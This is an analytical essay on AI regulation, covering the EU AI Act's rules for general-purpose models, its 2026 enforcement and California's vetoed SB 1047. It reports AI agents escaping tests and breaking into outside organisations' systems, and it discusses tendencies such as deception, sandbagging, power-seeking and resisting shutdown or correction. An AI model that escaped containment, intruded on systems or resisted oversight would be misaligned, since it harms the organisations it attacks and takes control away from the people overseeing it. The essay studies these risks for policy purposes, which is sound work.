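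Gebru and colleagues began with defects that a model passes on to every product built on it. A model trained on text from the internet may produce racist abuse, or repeat a stranger's phone number memorised from that text. Each company that builds on the model could try to find and block the number, but only the original developer can inspect the training data. If the law covered only finished applications, the developer could profit from all of them without being responsible for any. Gebru and colleagues therefore criticised the Council's exemption for developers who disclaim high-risk uses, comparing it to the privacy notices that people click through without reading.

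The brief's case for model-level rules also differs from the agent-centred one. Gebru and colleagues wanted a broad definition that would include even statistical models for allocating welfare benefits, if they could be adapted to many tasks. They also warned against writing particular tests into law, because there was no settled way to test models. Someone worried about rogue systems would have focused on the few most capable models and wanted tests above all.

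AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, likewise demanded rules for general-purpose AI while dismissing talk of doom as "a red herring". So people who rejected the agent-centred view were among the most active supporters of regulating models. The Act would probably have covered models in some form even without the Future of Life Institute.

### The case for regulating applications

In February 2023, three German legal scholars objected to the Council's text. In *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models*, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) accepted that these models carry serious risks but argued that the law should focus on "concrete high-risk applications, and not the pre-trained model itself".

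Hacker and colleagues reasoned that the Council's text would have treated a language model as a potential high-risk system because it could screen job applicants, mark exams or advise a judge, even if nearly all its customers used it to write marketing copy. Its developer would then have had to analyse and manage the risks of every possible use. They thought this was close to impossible, and that only the largest companies could afford to attempt it. They preferred to put the high-risk duties on the company that chooses the high-risk use, because it knows the setting. The developer would have to supply the information needed to comply.

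The April brief contains a reply to the three lawyers, though it does not mention them. Defects that come from training data are present whatever the application, and Gebru and colleagues argued that nobody can effectively repair them at the application stage. A developer can also document its data or test for bias without foreseeing every use.

The two sides were closer than this suggests. The final version of the lawyers' paper proposes three layers of obligations: minimum standards for all large generative models, high-risk duties for high-risk uses, and cooperation along the supply chain. It would also extend anti-discrimination law to developers. Hacker and colleagues were right about the Council's draft, since a duty to manage every conceivable use has no natural limit, and the adopted Act did not impose such a duty on model developers. Their focus on applications works less well for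 a model that does damage when nobody has applied it to anything. This happened in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Neither side was discussing that possibility in early 2023.

### Parliament, then Paris, Berlin and Rome

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. It proposed duties for developers of "foundation models" that would apply regardless of how the models were used. Developers would have to document and register their models and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

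That text would have required developers to design their models for appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, "corrigibility", safety and cybersecurity. The term "corrigibility" comes from AI safety research, where a corrigible system is one that does not resist when people try to correct it or shut it down. A legislator thinking only of fraudsters or biased hiring tools would have had no reason to use the term, so whoever proposed it had probably read some of the agent-centred literature. Most members voting on the text could have taken the word to mean only that a developer can fix the model. The adopted Act does not include it.

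In October, negotiators turned to a two-tier scheme that would reserve the heaviest duties for models that entail a systemic risk, which *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) calls "high-impact" foundation models. France, Germany and Italy then rejected binding rules for models of any size. In a joint paper of November 2023, they argued, much as Hacker and colleagues had, that the risk lies in the application of AI and not in the technology. They proposed that developers publish "model cards" describing what their models could do and follow a code of conduct, at first with no penalties for breaking it.

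France and Germany also had companies to protect. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were among the few European companies with a hope of competing with OpenAI, and both opposed the Parliament's approach. That commercial interest doesn't make the governments' argument wrong, but voluntary self-regulation was a poor answer to Gebru and colleagues' complaint that suppliers could choose how much to be responsible for.

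Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Parliament got binding duties on models. The three governments got a code, but as a way to comply with the duties instead of a substitute for them. The heaviest duties fell on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which the Commission said covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. No European company was known to have trained a model that large, which presumably made the deal easier for France and Germany to accept. The two-tier structure is therefore partly a product of industrial policy, regardless of anyone's views on AI risk.

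### What the Act requires

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built by other developers into a variety of systems. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, an exception that mattered a great deal in 2026.

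Article 53 requires every provider of such a model to write technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative within it. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) explains that these obligations aim to make general-purpose models easier to use in other products, and that the documentation duties do not apply to open-source models unless the models pose systemic risk. Article 53 puts the supplier-responsibility case into law, and its duties do not depend on models having goals or even being dangerous.

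The Act's upper tier covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models that significantly affects the EU market. The effect may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that harm must be able to spread at scale through the supply chain. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do.

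Under Article 51, a model belongs in this tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained with about a third of the threshold compute, so the presumption would not cover it, but the Commission could still designate it.

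The fixed threshold fits poorly with a definition that changes as the most advanced models improve. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also change the threshold without a new law.

Annex XIII lists the following criteria:

- the number of parameters;
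- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used in training, or a proxy such as cost or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- test results, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it;
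- the number of registered end-users.

Autonomy is a relevant criterion for anyone who fears losing control of AI. The two criteria about users don't address that fear, because a system that escapes from a laboratory is dangerous before it has any customers. They do make sense if the concern is a defective component, since a flaw in a model with 10,000 business customers becomes a flaw in all their products. The drafters put both concerns in one annex without ranking them.

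Article 55 sets the additional duties. A provider must evaluate its model, including by adversarial testing (red teaming), and assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. A provider does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the Act is much weaker than a licensing regime.

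### Recital 110 and the Code of Practice

The articles barely indicate which disasters a provider should look for. The legislators gave examples in *Recital 110*, part of the Act's introductory text, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties by itself. The recital starts with broad categories such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. It describes the risks as growing with a model's capabilities and reach, and as depending on factors including misuse, reliability, fairness and autonomy. Then it lists specific risks that "international approaches have so far identified".

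A Code of Practice published on 10 July 2025 later narrowed that list to four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Independent experts wrote the code for the Commission.

| Risk in Recital 110 | Kind of concern | Treatment in the 2025 Code |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Misuse | No heading of its own; mostly under weapons and cyber offence |
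| Issues of control relating to alignment with human intent | Loss of control | Named, as loss of control |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Misuse | Named |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Mainly misuse, though a model could attack unprompted | Named |
| Tool use, control of physical systems, interference with infrastructure | Either | Considered as a source of risk |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Mainly loss of control | Included under loss of control |
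| Harmful bias and discrimination | Social harm | Not named |
| Disinformation and harm to privacy | Social harm, often through misuse | Partly covered by harmful manipulation |
| A chain reaction affecting a whole city, field of activity or community | Any cause | Not named |

The recital's "international approaches" can easily be identified from its wording. Its phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at the British summit on 1 November 2023. Most of the other items, including the risk of a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, follow a code of conduct that the G7 group of rich democracies had published two days earlier. The G7 had taken several of these items, including self-replication, from promises that American AI companies made at the White House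 in July 2023.

European legislators therefore copied the two loss-of-control items along with everything else, much as the drafters of Biden's order seem to have done with the list in "Frontier AI Regulation". The wording is again weak evidence that they particularly feared rogue systems. But the copying does show how the agent-centred view could enter European law with very little debate. Once diplomats had agreed on the words, negotiators who were short of time could adopt them as an international consensus.

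The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of risks that companies might consider. Meyer reported in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (2025) that legislators who had shaped the Act were by then worried that the EU would dilute its rules under pressure from American technology companies and the Trump administration. The final Code still requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but leaves them to judge whether they have found any.

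So the harm that Gebru and colleagues cared about most dropped out of the upper tier, while loss of control stayed there in every draft. The backgrounds of the people who wrote the Code help to explain this. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist who had signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and the vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung, who was first author on "Frontier AI Regulation". Agent-centred researchers therefore helped to draft the Code, although neither man could write in whatever he liked, because nearly a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups took part in the consultation.

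The Code's wording also reflects concern about how models themselves might behave, not only about their misuse by terrorists and hackers. Its list of tendencies that can make a model risky includes deceiving people, seeking power, resisting changes to its goals and colluding with other AI systems. Two years earlier, Shevlane and colleagues had proposed testing models for nearly all of these tendencies.

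Each signatory must write a safety framework in which it sets tiers of risk and decides which are acceptable. It then tests its model against these tiers before release and again as circumstances change. The tests must be strong enough to bring out what the model can do, and must guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly. In most cases the company must also use independent outside evaluators. It reports the results to the AI Office, and must not release the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria.

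The Code requires evaluations of a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (the tools and access it has) "and/or" effects. The "and/or" leaves a loophole, since a company could rely heavily on capability tests, which are easier to run, and do little to find out whether its model is inclined to deceive people.

### Who signed, and who counts as a provider

The Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the Code's signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. xAI, the company of Elon Musk, who had been an early funder of the Future of Life Institute, signed only the chapter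 on safety and security, and so committed to testing for loss of control. It called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and declined the chapters on transparency and copyright, where the case for supplier responsibility is strongest.

The Commission published guidelines that same month to clarify whom the rules cover. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. This amount of computation is a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A start-up like the Dutch one with its hiring tool would almost never use that much, so the duties stay with the original developer, as the campaigners of 2022 and 2023 had wanted.

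*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that companies building agents on general-purpose models depend on the model developer's assurances about how the model will behave, and that large imbalances of power remain between these companies and the developers. A small firm with a legal right to documentation may still be unable to check it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. From 2 August 2026 it could evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duties on models were not in the 2021 proposal, but they took effect before the rules on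 high-risk uses, which were central to it and have been postponed to December 2027 or later.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, since his firm represents model providers in the EU. One set of requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Another covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release.

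Incidents involving AI agents then drew regulators' attention to loss of control. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). On 9 October the Act's scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that includes Bengio and Anderljung, held a special meeting on "incidents of loss of control", according to the European Commission.

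Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the panel that the requests to the most advanced developers covered security, including whether their models run in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026)). A regulator would ask this only if it saw the model itself as a possible intruder. By then such a breakout had already happened, so the regulator needed no theory to justify asking.

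Virkkunen doesn't seem to hold the agent-centred view. She suggested that companies' warnings about human extinction might be part of their marketing, said that present risks were mainly in cybersecurity, and named biological weapons and terrorists as more serious future dangers (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). She added that a company shouldn't put its system on the market if it thinks the system is very dangerous.

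On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had been filing incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She also said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. If so, a duty to report incidents is of limited use. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

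Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development before release, and another article exempts testing. Several lawyers have concluded that the Act does not cover a break-in during an internal test. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during the test phase but begins to apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. He said this had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). This is a bold reading, because the Act refers to a provider *placing* a model on the market, and a company does not become the provider's customer when a model attacks its servers.

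The Commission may have a better argument in Article 55, which covers systemic risks arising from a model's development as well as from its use. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's 2025 guidelines partly support this argument, because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and expect providers to manage its risks from then on. But the argument is strongest for a model the company has released or intends to release. A developer that kept its most capable system permanently in-house could still argue that it had never placed that system on the market.

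This gap comes from the Act's origins in product-safety law, which protects the people who buy or encounter a product and so begins at the point of sale. The supplier-responsibility case for covering models fits that tradition. The agent-centred view holds that a system can do harm before anyone sells it. Its supporters got loss of control into the list of risks, but they did not get a trigger that would apply the Act before sale.

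Enforcement also depends on staffing, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. In November, campaign groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to let the Office verify what companies declare about their computing and test results, because the most demanding duties depend largely on what companies themselves report. The Office has the legal means to do this under detailed rules on how it can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts, which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

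OpenAI and Anthropic had answered the Commission's questions by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not yet fined a model provider or withdrawn a model.

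## California's SB 1047 and its veto

California's SB 1047 would have imposed duties before a model's training began, whereas the EU's duties probably begin only when a company puts a model on the market. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, while the EU's AI Act was awaiting its final votes. He wanted the developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

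SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so a state law there could have had much of the effect of a federal one.

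### The text that reached the governor

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covers a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A run of that size would have cost about $140 million, so the compute threshold would have decided coverage at first. If computing prices halved, the same run would cost $70 million, and a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before any duty applied. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but the cost threshold would only have risen with inflation, so officials could not have extended the bill to a model that cost less to train, however dangerous it was.

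The bill had a separate test for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that level, the original developer was supposed to remain responsible. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its June analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that this was possible. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, but the company said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after roughly 200,000. Someone else could therefore alter a model with about one 65-millionth as much data as the developer used to train it.

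The final text also appears to contain a drafting error. It counts a lightly fine-tuned copy of a model as a "derivative", for which the original developer is responsible, only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes copies with cheaper fine-tuning, which are the ones most people would make.

The bill defines four kinds of "critical harm", and a model counts as dangerous if it could cause one or materially enable somebody else to:

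- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether the model carries them out or gives precise instructions;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
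- other harms of comparable gravity.

Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere does not count. Crimes such as theft usually require intent, which a court can't easily find in software, so the drafters based the third item on whether the conduct would be criminal if a human had done it. If a model was told to raise money and emptied thousands of bank accounts, its conduct would qualify, even though no one had asked it to steal.

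Before training a model, the developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model and account for later modifications, and when it would shut the model down. Before using the model for anything other than training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

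Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. These included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. But the bill let developers choose which tests to run, and it didn't require anyone to look for hidden goals or power-seeking, although Shevlane and colleagues had recommended doing so.

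### The shutdown duty and liability

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to promptly shut down any training run and any covered model or derivative under their control. They would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off a customer who had used enough computing power to train a covered model. Newspapers called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch", and Michigan Public (2024) described it as a precaution for systems that people misused or that "went rogue".

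Being able to shut down a released model helps against criminal use as well as against a model acting by itself. The bill's requirement that developers be able to stop a training run is harder to explain by fear of misuse, because a model in training normally has no users. This requirement is among the better evidence that the agent-centred view influenced the bill. It would have given limited protection against the danger that view describes, because developers did not have to test whether a model would try to prevent a shutdown.

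The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care. A developer that did so would not have breached this duty even if a catastrophe followed. This is narrower than Michigan Public's report that the bill would have made companies liable for harms caused by their models. The Attorney General could have sought damages, and fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeated violation.

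### What the amendments removed

Legislators amended the bill at least nine times, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates the last two rounds to 19 and 22 August. The February version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), called for developers to make a "positive safety determination" before training. To do so, a developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. A developer that certified this under penalty of perjury would avoid most of the other duties.

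A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer can't test a model without training it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), quotes the coalition's letter and includes a reply that a developer had only to decide whether it could make the determination, and if it couldn't, it could still train the model under safeguards. The coalition was therefore wrong that the bill prevented training, though it was right that asking for a sworn statement about a model that didn't exist was strange. In June the Assembly committee removed the whole mechanism, partly for this reason and partly because it saw little sense in exempting some of the models the bill was written to cover.

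| Subject | February 2024 | August 2024 | What the change removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Cheaper models that perform as well |
| Before training | A safety determination, or else safeguards and a protocol | Safeguards and a protocol for every covered model | The exemption for models judged harmless, and the threat of a perjury charge |
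| When to hold back | No training or release if an unreasonable risk remains | No use or release if an unreasonable risk remains | The ban on starting to train |
| Shutdown | All copies in the possession of "a person" | Copies the developer controls | Responsibility for copies that others have downloaded |
| Supervision | A Frontier Model Division that reviews certificates and sets standards | Statements to the Attorney General, and a nine-member board that approves regulations | A specialist regulator |
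| Fines | Possible for any violation | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Fines for carelessness that has not yet endangered anyone |
| Prices | Public price lists for models and computing | No rule | A competition measure with little connection to safety |

The ban on starting to train was the provision closest to the agent-centred view. Under the February version of the bill, a developer could not begin training if there was an unreasonable risk that "an individual, or the covered model itself" might use the model's capabilities to cause a critical harm. That version's ban on release mentioned only individuals. The final bill dropped the ban on training, but its ban on use and release covered harm caused by the model itself, so the concern about a model's own conduct now applied after training.

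Another change made the bill less like a licensing law. The June text would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The final version required yearly reports from auditors but no certificate.

Several of the August changes followed a July letter from Anthropic, which offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. The company argued that the science of AI safety was too young for officials to prescribe precautions, and that the law should hold companies responsible for the catastrophes they caused. It asked legislators to remove the Frontier Model Division, to remove penalties imposed before any harm had occurred, and to have courts consider the quality of a company's safety protocol when judging whether that company had taken reasonable care. The legislature largely agreed to all three requests.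 On 21 August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

Penalties imposed after harm occurs suit harms that a company can survive and pay for, but they are poorly suited to the last steps of Carlsmith's argument, in which people permanently lose power and nobody could collect a fine. The final bill partly met this objection by letting the Attorney General ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt. Amodei had signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, yet his company helped to remove some of the provisions that this concern most strongly supports.

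### Who supported the bill, and why

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside organisations that propose it or work for its passage. SB 1047 had three. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the group that organised the extinction statement. Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic power, and Encode Justice is a youth organisation concerned with AI. The Action Fund clearly brought the agent-centred view to the bill, but the coalition as a whole didn't depend on that view.

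Wiener himself seldom relied on the agent-centred view. He told the Assembly committee that the past decade had shown what happens when a new technology grows unchecked. He defended the threshold of 10^26 operations by arguing that no existing model had reached it and that, without tests, nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation. "Frontier AI Regulation" calls this the unexpected capabilities problem, and it applies whether the danger comes from a model or from its users. The bill's opening findings warn about AI that is not "properly subject to human controls", but their examples are weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons.

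The two committees cited different dangers to justify the bill. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee said its central concern was the harm that powerful models could do "in the hands of malicious actors". In June the Assembly committee called the amended bill a strong framework against "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction", a phrase it took from an open letter by current and former OpenAI employees. Legislators could vote for the bill for either reason, and the recorded votes don't show how many did so because of concern about loss of control.

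The scientists who supported the bill were more worried about loss of control than their statements to legislators suggest. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, told the Senate committee that the risks were "very real" and that the law needed effective enforcement. Bengio wrote of risks to democracies and public safety. In August both signed a public letter with Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, which called the bill the bare minimum and stressed that it did not require companies to obtain a licence. Russell had co-written a 2016 paper on shutdown with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, so he probably valued the bill's shutdown duty for agent-centred reasons, but the letter's case for the bill did not depend on those reasons.

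People who feared only terrorists and hackers would still have wanted most of SB 1047, including the threshold, the protection of model weights, the tests and the identity checks on customers of computing clusters. They would have had less reason to include the clause on crimes a model commits without supervision, the duty to be able to stop training, or the requirement to report behaviour that no user had requested. These provisions go further than the single phrase about human control in Biden's order, and one of the bill's sponsors was an organisation founded to address the danger of losing that control. The agent-centred view therefore influenced SB 1047, although the bill would have covered the same models without it.

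### The opponents' objections

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online teaching company Coursera, argued in his newsletter *The Batch* in June 2024 that legislators should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that safety rules for blenders make sense, but that if the law held motor manufacturers responsible for every harmful machine that used their motors, they would stop making motors or make them too weak to be useful. Ng also cited Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is not a property of a model.

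Ng's comparison works well for products built for a particular setting. A company that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model knows more about its patients than the model's developer does. The comparison works less well for a general model that people can use directly. A motor does nothing until an engineer builds it into a machine, and the law can then regulate whoever sells the machine, but someone can ask a model for help with a cyberattack without any such manufacturer being involved. The comparison fails for a model that breaks into a network unprompted, since nobody has chosen that application. Ng could reply that the models of 2024 weren't capable of this, but that would be an argument for waiting rather than for regulating applications.

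Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, known for her work on image recognition, worried mainly about the bill's effect on open models and academic research. In *Fortune* in August 2024, she argued that the bill would punish developers for what others did with their models. She also feared that the shutdown duty would deter people from building on open models, which universities depend on because they can't afford to train their own.

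Li's fear about shutdown was already out of date. The Chamber of Commerce had made the same complaint, and the June amendments had excluded copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown requirement. The Assembly committee told open-source programmers that they could "rest easy", since the models they downloaded would not contain a kill switch. But Li was right that the bill could affect research indirectly. The final bill would have required developers to consider the risks of some modified copies before releasing the original. A cautious company might therefore have kept its largest model closed, and a university that had planned to study that model would have lost access, even though the bill placed no duties on the university.

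Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, said that the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk promoted by a few think tanks, and that most researchers and engineers considered the idea nonsense or at least premature. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made a similar objection in its letter to the Senate committee, complaining of "speculative fiction" about machines running amok. The committee answered by quoting Hinton, Bengio and the extinction statement, which shows that serious experts disagreed with LeCun but not that they were right. If LeCun was right, legislators should have deleted the clause on unsupervised crimes and perhaps the duty to be able to stop training. He would have needed another argument against the provisions on weapons and cyberattacks, which rest on a different premise.

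OpenAI opposed the bill on the grounds that regulating frontier models was a federal matter. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that these models affect national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and could drive companies out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any specific provision, and that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving the state because it would apply to any company doing business there. There is a good case for a single national standard, but Congress had not passed one then, and still had not more than two years later.

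A coalition of business and free-market groups also complained, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, that some of the bill's mandates exceeded those of the EU AI Act. The shutdown requirement and the yearly audits did. The EU Act is stricter in other respects, since its threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower and the Commission can fine a company before anyone has suffered harm.

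According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

### Newsom's first claim: the bill misses small models

In his veto message, Newsom made two criticisms of how the bill determined which models it covered. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made both in the spring, when it called the definition of a covered model "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow". The criticisms need separate answers, because fixing one problem could make the other worse.

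Newsom's first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". He was right that the bill had a gap. It would not have covered small distilled models or the drug-discovery program that suggested thousands of poisons, and it had no equivalent of the lower threshold for biological models in Biden's order.

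The February bill would have covered part of that gap, since it included models that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. Industry objected that nobody could tell which models this meant, and the Senate committee agreed that the wording was unclear. In response, legislators dropped the performance test and added the $100 million minimum, which is partly why the amended bill missed efficient models.

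In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied that this criticism is a reason to sign a wider bill rather than none. He doubted that Newsom believed it. TheWrap reported that Newsom had warned earlier that month that the bill would have "a chilling effect on the industry", and extending it to small developers would have made that effect worse. Mowshowitz also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who thought there were very good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as keeping the field open to start-ups. Both suspected that lobbying explained the veto. Newsom's inconsistency supports their suspicion but is not direct evidence of his motives.

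There was little sign that SB 1047 would make California's legislators think they had finished regulating AI, which is one way a partial law can be worse than none. The bill expressly left other laws in force, and Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the 30 days before his veto.

A law has to specify which models to test, and SB 1047 did so with a compute threshold, the kind of first filter that Heim and Koessler recommended. The bill required developers of models above the threshold to write a protocol and run tests, and the remaining risk then determined whether they could release the model. Newsom wanted to evaluate a system's "actual risks" regardless of its size, but his criticism would have been stronger if he had proposed another way to choose the models.

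### Newsom's second claim: the bill burdens harmless uses

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. His objection resembles Ng's argument and the reasoning behind the EU's original draft.

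The claim is wrong for most businesses. The bill's duties applied to the model's developer and didn't increase with each new use. A bakery that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had nothing to file, and neither would the firm that built the chatbot, unless it spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Mowshowitz points out that paperwork on basic functions comes instead from regulating by function, because each company then has to work out which rules apply to what it is doing.

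The criticism is still partly true, because the decision to release was all or nothing. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of helping someone make a virus, people who wanted recipes couldn't have used it either. A company that runs the model on its own servers could often solve this by blocking dangerous requests or checking who its customers are, but neither measure works for published weights. The burden on harmless uses would therefore have fallen mostly on open models, which the veto message doesn't mention.

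The more serious problem is that Newsom's three conditions don't cover the disasters the bill was meant to prevent. Suppose a developer sells a powerful model only for writing advertisements, which isn't high-risk, involves no critical decisions and uses no sensitive data. A rule for advertising software would not require the developer to protect the model's weights, even though a thief could copy them and use them to attack a power grid, or the model could get out of the developer's network by itself. Because a rule based on intended use fails in both cases, people who fear only misuse can make this objection to Newsom, as can those who hold the agent-centred view.

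Newsom disagreed with opponents of the bill who, like LeCun, said there was no problem to solve. He also rejected the view that California had no role in national security, and said a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted a law based on more evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He pointed to the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing.

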